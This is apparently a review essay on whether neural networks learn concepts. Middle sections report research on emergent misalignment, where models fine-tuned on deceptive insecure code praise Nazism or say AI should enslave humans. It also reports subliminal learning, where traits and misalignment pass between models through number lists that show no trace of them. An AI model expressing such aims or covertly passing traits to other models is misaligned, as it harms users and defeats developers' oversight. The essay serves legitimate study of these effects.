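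This supports the convergent abstraction hypothesis, the idea that learners with the same data may form different abstractions if their architectures differ. But it only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Every planet in Liu's orbit data circled a star of the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on position. In Vafa's data the stars had different masses, and two positions would not be enough to tell how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues also used probes to look for forces and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test. They showed that the information was present in an easily readable form, but not that the network would use it to generalize to a new task.

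### What makes a transfer test diagnostic

The pigeon experiments suggest that a new test case is useful only if the candidate rules give different answers to it. A display of two different icons met this condition, but new displays of 16 icons did not. The experimenter therefore needs a specific shortcut in mind when choosing test cases, and a test that rules out colour matching may not rule out another shortcut that nobody has thought of.

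A learner that has the concept must also be able to do the new task. Vafa's team checked this by giving the true state to a simple method. The target examples should be few or contain the same ambiguity as the original training examples. If the bakery's programmer wants to know whether her network recognizes croissants by their shape or by the blue tray they usually sit on, she should test it with croissants on other trays. Fine-tuning it on hundreds of such pictures first would teach it to ignore the tray, and the test would no longer show what it had learned before.

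Failure is harder to interpret than success because a learner may lack the concept, or have it and not apply it to the new case. In Tartaglini's results, the same pretrained network scored 50 percent on squiggles after fine-tuning on photographs, but over 96 percent on photographs after fine-tuning on squiggles. Before fine-tuning, a simple classifier could use the network's features to judge sameness in each collection with 80 to 100 percent accuracy. The failure on squiggles therefore doesn't show that pretraining had supplied nothing useful for comparing shapes, because fine-tuning on photographs hadn't trained the network to use it.

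Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they tested three leading language models of 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions and a few values of the force, without saying that these values were forces, and asked for the missing ones. Most of the predictions were poor. The models were trained on a great deal of physics, so they probably failed because they did not recognize that Newton's law applied, rather than because they had not learned it.

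A much older dispute concerns the same distinction. Gary Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-old infants who had heard two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as ABA, where the first and third are the same, could recognize the pattern in new syllables. A simple network could not, and Marcus argued that such networks learn only associations between particular sounds. Jon Willits replied in 2013 that the network had learned the pattern, but had also learned never to predict sounds that were absent from its training. After a little practice with new sounds, it learned sequences that followed the old pattern faster than sequences that broke it. The network started from the same weights for both kinds of sequence, so well-scaled weights can't explain the difference.

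Huang, Huebner and Willits (2022), in *Generalization and Transfer Learning in Neural Networks*, extended the argument to vision. They trained small networks to name coloured shapes that appeared in only one half of a grid. The networks learned to name the shapes perfectly in that half but stayed at chance in the other, where the input had always been blank. When training continued on the whole grid, some networks named shapes in the new half perfectly within 100,000 trials, while networks without pretraining needed at least 600,000.

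Huang and colleagues infer that the networks already had abstract representations of the shapes and only had to connect them to new inputs. That's plausible, but this comparison is weaker than the one with syllables. The networks without pretraining began with tiny random weights, between −0.01 and 0.01, so some of the pretrained networks' advantage may have come from the size of their weights. A better control would be a network pretrained for just as long on the same grid with randomly assigned names.

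In another experiment in the study, the researchers left one shape out of training. The networks identified its colour and size perfectly but never gave it the right name, because they had learned that this name was always wrong. A single overall score would not have shown that colour and size transferred completely.

How quickly a network learns several new tasks may reveal more than whether it succeeds at one. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural network's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) trained networks to classify ellipses by a combination of properties such as area and roundness. Some networks had separate detectors for these two properties, while others had detectors that responded to both together. The speed at which the networks learned new classifications revealed this difference, which standard comparisons of weights and internal activity did not.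 So far, they have shown this with toy arithmetic and ellipses, and they are still testing whether it works for objects in natural images.

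## Language models that generalize broadly from narrow training

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. These unintended changes are informative because they show which things are linked inside the model. In one set of experiments, a model that learned to write unsafe code also began recommending crimes. In another, a model trained only on lists of numbers began to prefer owls. The first result may depend on something like a concept of a bad character, but the second shows that a change that looks just as meaningful can come from data that contain no mention of it.

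### Misbehaviour learned from insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. But when asked ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also sometimes praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice, or asserted that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want.

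Another language model graded the answers. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the misbehaviour spreads.

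Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests made it more obedient but not broadly malicious. The most revealing control used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it openly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the 2025 paper that first reported the phenomenon, the user wanted the code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

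This control works like the displays of two icons in the pigeon experiments. Both versions contained insecure code, but only the version that deceives the user caused the misbehaviour. Insecure code was therefore not enough to cause it, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters.

The effect doesn't depend on code. Other researchers produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and it appeared in up to 40 percent of answers. It also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained before the narrow training, so losing the good behaviour that developers add after pretraining can't fully explain it.

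### Two explanations for the spread

On the inference account, one of two that Nadaf distinguishes, pretraining leaves a model with a representation of the kind of author behind a text. This helps with prediction because authors are fairly consistent. Someone who gives reckless medical advice, for example, is more likely to give reckless financial advice too. Code that secretly harms the person who asked for it is evidence of a bad author, so fine-tuning on such code shifts the representation toward a bad author. The model uses this representation for every subject, so its answers change on all of them. If the code is requested for a security class, it is no longer evidence of a bad author, since a decent teacher might write the same code.

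Under the accumulation account, the model doesn't need to represent an author. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that reduce errors in predicting insecure code. Some of those directions also happen to affect answers about history or boredom, and these side effects add up.

Only the inference account gives much support to step 3, the claim that reused features are concepts. It implies that one internal state stands for a kind of person, applies to text about very different subjects and guides behaviour. It also implies that this state exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Researchers can check whether it does.

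### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for such a state in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's activity reflected the description of the speaker.

Nadaf repeated this for code, medicine, finance and sports, and in each kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. The part they shared overlapped by only 0.182 with a similar subspace for writing style. This shared part applied to texts with little vocabulary in common, like the features that work in several languages.

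Nadaf then tested whether the subspace affected behaviour. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 27.7 percent of unrelated questions. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.0 percent. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left it at 27.5 percent. Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning it. As the strength of the addition increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 45.4 percent, while a random addition of the same size had no effect.

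Nadaf fixed the subspace first, which makes this better evidence than a comparison of models before and after harmful training. Such a comparison will always find some direction that differs, and that direction may be a by-product. Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned separately, on medical, financial and sports advice, had also shifted in nearly the same direction as one another.

However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the domain it was trained on, which was the behaviour the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. Nadaf may have removed the specific mechanism that turns narrow misbehaviour into broad misbehaviour, or simply the model's ability to play any bad character. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because it had the same number of directions but may have carried much less of the model's activity. Removing the subspace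 after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so either the finished model has other ways to produce it or this weaker intervention is not strong enough to remove the rest.

More seriously, this model didn't reproduce the security-class result. When Nadaf fine-tuned it on the code datasets, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for models trained on the educational version. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first training step, which moved the model further towards misaligned answers when the code was deceptive. But this difference was only about 7 percent of the movement the two versions had in common, and by one measure a first step on harmless conversations pointed more strongly in that direction than a first step on either version of the code. The accumulation account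 explains this shared drift better than the inference account does.

All these results come from one model. They are good evidence that it had a general representation of reckless speakers before fine-tuning, and weaker evidence that fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour because the model draws inferences about who wrote the training text.

### Where the persona account runs into trouble

Researchers often call a model's representation of an author a persona. Several groups have found persona features that influence emergent misalignment, including one in GPT-4o that also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. But whether fine-tuning works through such a feature seems to depend on the fine-tuning method.

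Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, compared ordinary fine-tuning with a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each table of weights:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

W₀ is the original table, B and A are two narrow tables, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. The rank r is the number of columns in B. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it has 64,000.

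After LoRA training on insecure code, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning on the same data. LoRA moved the model's activity towards the misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that changing a shared persona is a shortcut for fitting the data. In their account, LoRA's small correction has to use this shortcut, but full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding without it. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice led to misaligned answers about 22 percent of the time, perhaps because the advice is closer to the ordinary prose of the test questions.

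Drake and Eberstadt also tried to prevent misalignment by pushing the model's activity away from the persona while it trained on bad medical advice. This roughly doubled the share of misaligned answers, from about 24 to 50 percent. Nadaf set the model's activity along the persona directions to zero, whereas Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount, which training can offset. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but they show that intervening on a persona direction can backfire.

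Another complication is that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's whole system of personas. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they repeated a question as the same character. Averaged over four model families, a measure of this consistency fell by 75 percent after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code.

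Much of this deterioration therefore comes from fine-tuning in general. The rest doesn't look like a simple switch from a good character to a bad one. Costa and Vicente found no detectable loss of general knowledge, but in one model the internal representations of different characters varied along fewer dimensions than before.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, consider a simpler possibility, that fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its earlier safety training. They fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the highest-rated ones did too, to a lesser degree. Good answers don't suggest a malicious author, so forgetting more naturally explains the misalignment they caused. But forgetting can't explain why a model without safety training becomes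 misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code but not on secure code.

Betley and colleagues also got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted like computer code, which resembled the training data. If the model's representation of the author applied equally everywhere, the format would not matter. The persona therefore seems to be partly general and partly tied to the circumstances in which the model learned to express it.

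Even if the persona is a concept, it may not be very human-like. People distinguish a careless ski instructor from someone who wants to enslave humanity, and few would expect the first to become the second. Yet training these models on reckless sports advice can lead them both to give careless advice and to express a desire to enslave humanity.

### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

Insecure code is at least related to harm, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, used training data with no apparent connection to the resulting behaviour. They gave one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, an instruction saying it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the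 remaining replies without giving it the instruction.

The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction, or from teachers that favoured other animals, had no comparable effect. Cloud and colleagues call the effect subliminal learning.

Emergent misalignment can also pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. Cloud's team fine-tuned a teacher model, GPT-4.1, on insecure code, had it produce lists of numbers, and removed every list that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time. The rate was below 1 percent when the teacher had been trained on secure code or on the educational version of the insecure code.

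The numbers probably don't contain a hidden code for "owl" that any reader could learn. When the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences didn't change. The effect also usually disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

### Why shared starting weights help

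Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can transmit a trait. In a simple version that uses squared error, the teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ, a list with one number for each weight. Let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.

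The student then takes one small step to reduce this difference. Its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes entry by entry and add up the results:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

The right side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. Unless it is exactly zero, which is rare, the student moves at least partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the input was about. The argument holds only if J is the same for both models, which is why the starting weights matter. With different weights, the same outputs would require different changes.

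The theorem covers a single tiny step and doesn't say how strong the effect will be. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, whereas the owl teacher only had an instruction in its prompt. (Cloud's team got similar results with teachers that had learned their preference by fine-tuning.)

An experiment with handwritten digits shows the mechanism in networks that don't process language. Researchers trained a small teacher network to recognize digits and gave it some extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. A student network with the same starting weights as the teacher was then trained only to copy those extra outputs on random inputs. It became good at recognizing digits even though it never saw a digit or a label during training. A student with different starting weights did not become good at recognizing them.

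### How far the effect depends on the model and the training method

The theorem shows that shared weights are sufficient for some transfer, but not that they are necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether they are necessary, using Pythia and OLMo, two families of small language models whose pretraining is public. They found that some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones, so they trained new models for the comparison.

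The teacher models were fine-tuned to favour an animal, and the student models were fine-tuned on numbers the teachers generated. The table shows how many students preferred the animal more strongly than any student trained on neutral numbers did, and the median gain among the students that passed that threshold.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
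|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has more successes than chance would produce, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, although they help a great deal in Pythia. In OLMo, models with different starting weights but the same pretraining text transferred slightly more than models with the same weights and different text. Cloud's team tested far fewer combinations of models and settings, and could easily have missed effects this small. The largest gains between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' command of language, so these gains may overstate what would happen in practice.

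*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports larger-scale examples in which ordinary-looking text passed a liking for Ronald Reagan or New York City from one family of models to another. This is a different and less surprising kind of transfer, because the meaning of sentences can carry faint traces of an attitude.

The role of the training method is also in dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that preferences transferred best at intermediate LoRA ranks and not at all with full fine-tuning. The claim in their title is too strong, because Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia, and other experimenters later obtained it in the Qwen model that Nief's team had used. These later experiments used a suitable learning rate for each rank. With enough data, preferences transferred at every rank and with full fine-tuning,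 which needed hundreds of thousands of examples instead of 10,000.

Nief's team also fine-tuned a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model that it is Qwen. At one rank, the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned a wolf 50.4 percent of the time with that instruction and 12.9 percent without it. With cats and eagles, most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the trained correction only at the word "Qwen". The student had learned to produce a certain answer after a certain cue, whereas a person's liking for wolves doesn't depend on a cue like that.

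### What the numbers contain

If the lists of numbers don't mention owls, something else about them must differ. Tang and colleagues tested the simplest possibility, that the teacher uses some numbers more often than others. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. Then they took replies from an ordinary model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists had no order and no relation to the prompt.

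These artificial lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. When Cloud's team had shuffled the teacher's numbers among its replies, which also preserves their frequencies, transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply. Another group got the same result with Qwen and Gemma models, and both groups concluded that the signal lay in the sequences. Tang and colleagues suggest that this varies by model. Their models were also smaller and had no training as assistants, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

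The frequency of certain numbers in training data can affect a model's preferences because the model cannot adjust each token's probability independently. It computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so raising one score tends to raise others. In one experiment, making "owl" more likely also made "087" more likely, and a prompt containing "087" could make the model favour owls, though the number has nothing to do with owls as animals. Other researchers traced most of the transfer to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Still others found that the student learns something close to a fixed vector added to its activity. These accounts may describe different stages of one process.

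Transfer is easier to explain when the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token, because that list includes probabilities for words such as "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. Tang and colleagues found that this kind of transfer worked between different models, with no consistent advantage for identical pairs. When they excluded animal names from the list, transfer dropped sharply, and from a smaller to a larger Pythia model it almost vanished.

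### How a statistical signal can look conceptual

The results of subliminal learning can look very conceptual. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, and did the same for animals and cities. Training on numbers from a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In about three-quarters of 900 such tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and the gains tended to go to related answers.

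The model had already learned to group emerald with green during pretraining on text. Training the student on the numbers only pushed it in a direction that affects both words, rather than teaching it about greenness. Teachers with similar favourites also shifted their number frequencies in similar ways, and this similarity partly predicted which answers would become more likely, with a correlation of 0.63 for colours.

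The effect also extends to images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a model that can process both text and images, and trained students on numbers alone. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated photographs moved towards the teacher's favourite thing. When an image generator used a student whose teacher favoured cats to interpret the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing cats rose by 8.9 percentage points. Adding one constant vector to the original model's activity at every position, whatever the input, could reproduce, and even exceed, the shift in the photographs' representations, so transfer from numbers to pictures may not require an abstract concept of cats.

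These results separate the question of what the second task's features represent from the question of what the first task taught, which transfer experiments often merge. The student may well have a concept of owls or cats, but it didn't get that concept from training on numbers. Its new answers aren't evidence that it did, because random draws with the right frequencies can also produce them.

Amjith's team also varied the teacher's attitude. Students named a cat as an animal they loved 42 percent of the time if their teacher loved cats and 39 percent of the time if it hated them, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The students mostly picked up the topic from the numbers. But they rarely chose crimson as their favourite colour if the teacher hated it, so students can sometimes pick up an attitude too.

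The security-class control applies the same test to emergent misalignment by keeping the code and changing the intention behind it. In GPT-4o, this change made a large difference, unlike in the cat experiment. A hidden statistical signal in the code can't explain that difference by itself, because both versions contained the same code.

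## How far networks' categories match human ones

A network could have real concepts and transfer them widely without sharing any of them with people, just as the pigeons' concept of variety was not the human concept of sameness. To test step 4, researchers have to compare networks with people directly, and they have mostly used pictures.

### The odd one out

In a common test, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, which shows which two the person considers most alike. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most image networks pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

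A network can take this test without extra training. The similarity of pictures i and j is the dot product of its activity for each:

S_ij = x_i · x_j

The network's odd one out is the picture that isn't in the most similar pair. As with a transfer score, rotating the features doesn't change the result, so we can't tell from it which individual features the network has.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that scaling up networks trained on ImageNet made them more accurate but didn't consistently make their choices more like people's. Networks trained on pictures with text, or on larger and more varied collections, matched people's choices substantially better. The match was good for food and animals and weak for objects related to sport or royalty.

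In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues asked at what level the disagreement arises. They collected judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet: pictures from broadly different categories, pictures from within one category, and triplets that tested whether people noticed the boundary between categories. The table shows how often networks gave the same answer as most people; guessing would score about 33 percent. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

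| Type of triplet | Networks as pretrained | After alignment | One person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The pretrained networks were good at finding category boundaries, and the best of them matched the majority more often than individual people did. They were much worse at relating broad categories to each other, and one widely used classifier barely beat guessing. That classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. This is to be expected, because its training rewards separating lizards from everything else but not placing them nearer to fish than to limes.

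The "after alignment" column comes from networks that Muttenthaler's team had fine-tuned to imitate human judgements. They started with a strong pretrained network, froze it, and fitted one table of weights W and one list of constants b to existing odd-one-out choices:

x′ = Wx + b

W can stretch, shrink and mix the directions the network already has, but it can't add information about the picture. With this small change, the network agreed with people's choices 61.7 percent of the time, on a test where the inconsistency of human answers limits any score to about 66.7 percent. This suggests that the features already contained much of what people use to judge similarity, but the network weighted it differently than people do. The researchers then had the adjusted network judge a very large number of new triplets and fine-tuned other networks on its answers.

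The scores before alignment matter most for step 4, because alignment indirectly taught the networks the answers. But the aligned networks also transferred better. When learning new categories from a single example of each, they were more accurate in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people don't. Some of this gain may have come from copying a stronger network rather than people.

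Muttenthaler's team also tested two general-purpose models from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better pretrained image networks, but did clearly worse than the aligned ones. Training on vast amounts of human text had evidently not given them a human sense of which pictures belong together.

### Learning the same categories as people

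People use concepts to learn new categories as well as to judge similarity. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and networks learn a new category from examples. In one task, 91 people each decided which of two dinosaurs would like each of 120 presents, shown as photographs, and got feedback after every choice. Each group's hidden rule used one property of the pictured thing, either how metallic it was, how closely it was related to food, or how closely it was related to animals. No photograph appeared twice, so people had to generalize. In a second task, 82 people each made 60 choices between two photographs to earn points that depended on the same properties.

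The researchers took frozen features from 86 pretrained networks. For each photograph, they trained a simple linear model on the features and correct answers of the ones the person had already seen, then had it predict the next answer. They scored each network by how well these predictions matched what the person chose, right or wrong:

R² = 1 − L_network / L_random

L measures how badly a set of predictions fits people's choices, so a network that does no better than guessing scores 0.

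All but one of the networks beat guessing. Networks trained with CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Several predicted people's choices better than the human-derived features the researchers used to construct the tasks. CLIP networks usually learn from far more pictures than others do, but this doesn't fully explain their lead. When Demircan's team compared networks of the same size trained on the same collection, those trained with captions still matched people's choices better than those trained on pictures alone.

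This is good evidence that networks have features close to the human concepts of metal, food and animals. It can't show how many concepts networks have that people lack, because the researchers derived every rule from human similarity judgements.

The study also tested networks that other researchers had adjusted to be more human-like. None of the three adjustment methods consistently improved the match with human learning, even though one, from an earlier study by Muttenthaler and others, used people's odd-one-out judgements of images from the same collection of photographs. A network can therefore be adjusted to match human similarity judgements more closely without generalizing in a more human-like way.

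Networks' categories seem to match human ones less closely as the categories become more abstract. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, compared over 200 pretrained networks with macaques, American children and adults, and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. Each of the three tasks required choosing the picture that matched a sample. The first depended on similarity in appearance and meaning, the second on the regularity of shapes, and the third on relations between items. The networks' choices, like the monkeys', differed more from those of human adults as the tasks became more abstract.

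Li and Henderson's team suggest that such networks may resemble an earlier stage in the evolution or development of human thought. The team found that the networks' internal representations shared structure with those of all the human groups. But monkeys and networks could depart from adult judgements for quite different reasons. The same-different experiments are also a reason for caution, because some networks that had failed to learn the relation learned it after better training.

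### Shape and texture

People recognize objects mainly by shape, which is why they can identify a cat from a line drawing. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks do the same. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Their score ignores answers that name neither source:

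shape preference = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9 percent. ResNet-50 scored 22.1 percent, so it usually called the cat an elephant.

The networks' preference for texture over shape came from the training data as much as from their design. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer indicated what an object was. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape preference of 81 percent. It also transferred better to the other kind of image. Without fine-tuning, its five best guesses included the right answer for 82.6 percent of ordinary photographs, compared with 16.4 percent of repainted ones for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

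On a separate task of locating objects, features based on shape, which are more human-like, were no better on their own than features based on texture. The network trained only on repainted pictures scored 70.6 and the ordinary one 70.7. A network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs scored 75.1, so the gain came from learning with both.

For several years, most researchers accepted that convolutional networks were biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the original test. The "texture" in the repainted pictures included colours and pieces of outline. It also covered the background, so the pictures contained much more texture than shape. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

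Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into nine squares and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with 36 smaller squares. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and converted photographs to grey to remove colour. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the altered photographs. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

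| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer trained with CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 squares and shuffled. Each square keeps its texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have stayed fairly accurate. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 relies on local shape, meaning the parts and short stretches of outline that fit within a small area.

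That conclusion is convincing, but it doesn't fully overturn the earlier one. A network could recognize objects without texture when shape is available and still follow texture when the two conflict. The smoothing also left about half of the texture in place, by the researchers' own measure, and shuffling creates edges that no photograph contains. ResNet-50's results in the new test are still far from human ones, but the difference is now described as small details versus whole objects rather than texture versus shape.

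The cues networks rely on also depend on the subject of the images. Burgert's team trained the same kind of network on satellite pictures and medical images, and found that it relied more on texture in the satellite pictures and more on colour in the medical images. Fields and housing estates differ mostly in texture, so a network that uses texture to tell them apart isn't necessarily making a mistake.

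Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that people often can't recognize either source in the repainted pictures. The original score leaves out pictures in which a network recognizes neither, so a network that names the shape in 8 percent of pictures and the texture in 2 percent gets the same score as one that manages 80 and 20 percent. Kim and colleagues made a new collection of pictures, each showing either a clear shape or a clear texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this collection, compared with 0.77 on the old one. But they had chosen half of the categories for their distinctive shapes and half for their distinctive textures, which may have made an even result more likely. Their test also can't show which cue a network would follow when the two conflict, because none of the new pictures contains such a conflict.

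Newer networks' categories are generally closer to people's. In Kim's tests, networks trained with captions preferred shape, and so did DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. Ordinary classifiers have changed less. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, but that guiding their training with language shifts them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that generative models, which learn to produce pictures as well as classify them, also rely more on shape than traditional convolutional networks.

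CLIP's success in both the learning tasks and the shuffling test may simply come from its training captions, which people wrote using human categories. A network that learns these categories may well have human-like concepts, but its ability to transfer doesn't make them human-like.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial images, which look unchanged to people but fool networks, show how far a network's categories can depart from ours. To make one, an attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's scores, then changes every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the score of a chosen wrong answer.

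Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether these invisible changes exploit a mere glitch or a real regularity in photographs. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and f(x) is the value of a feature for picture x. The feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

A useful feature is also robust if its average correlation with the correct label stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst possible small change to every picture. A feature that is useful but not robust helps to classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse that correlation with changes too small to see.

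To find out whether networks learn such features, the researchers made a training set that looks completely wrong to a person:

1. They took a photograph of, for example, a dog and chose another class, such as cat.
2. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", though it still looked like a dog.
4. They repeated this for the whole collection, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

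On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network classified 63.3 percent of photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for a normally trained network. A faint trace of the visible features might have leaked into the labels, so the researchers also made a version in which all dogs were labeled as cats, all cats as some other class, and so on. A network that learned to rely on visible features from this version would get the normal photographs wrong, but the network trained on it still scored 43.7 percent.

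These patterns also carry over between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on altered pictures made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images, which suggests that different networks learn similar invisible patterns. Such features are general, useful and shared, but match no human concept. They are the clearest evidence that steps 1 to 3 could hold for a feature while step 4 fails.

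*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use predictive patterns from those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. An adversarial image alone therefore doesn't show that a network has a non-human concept. The retraining experiment is much better evidence.

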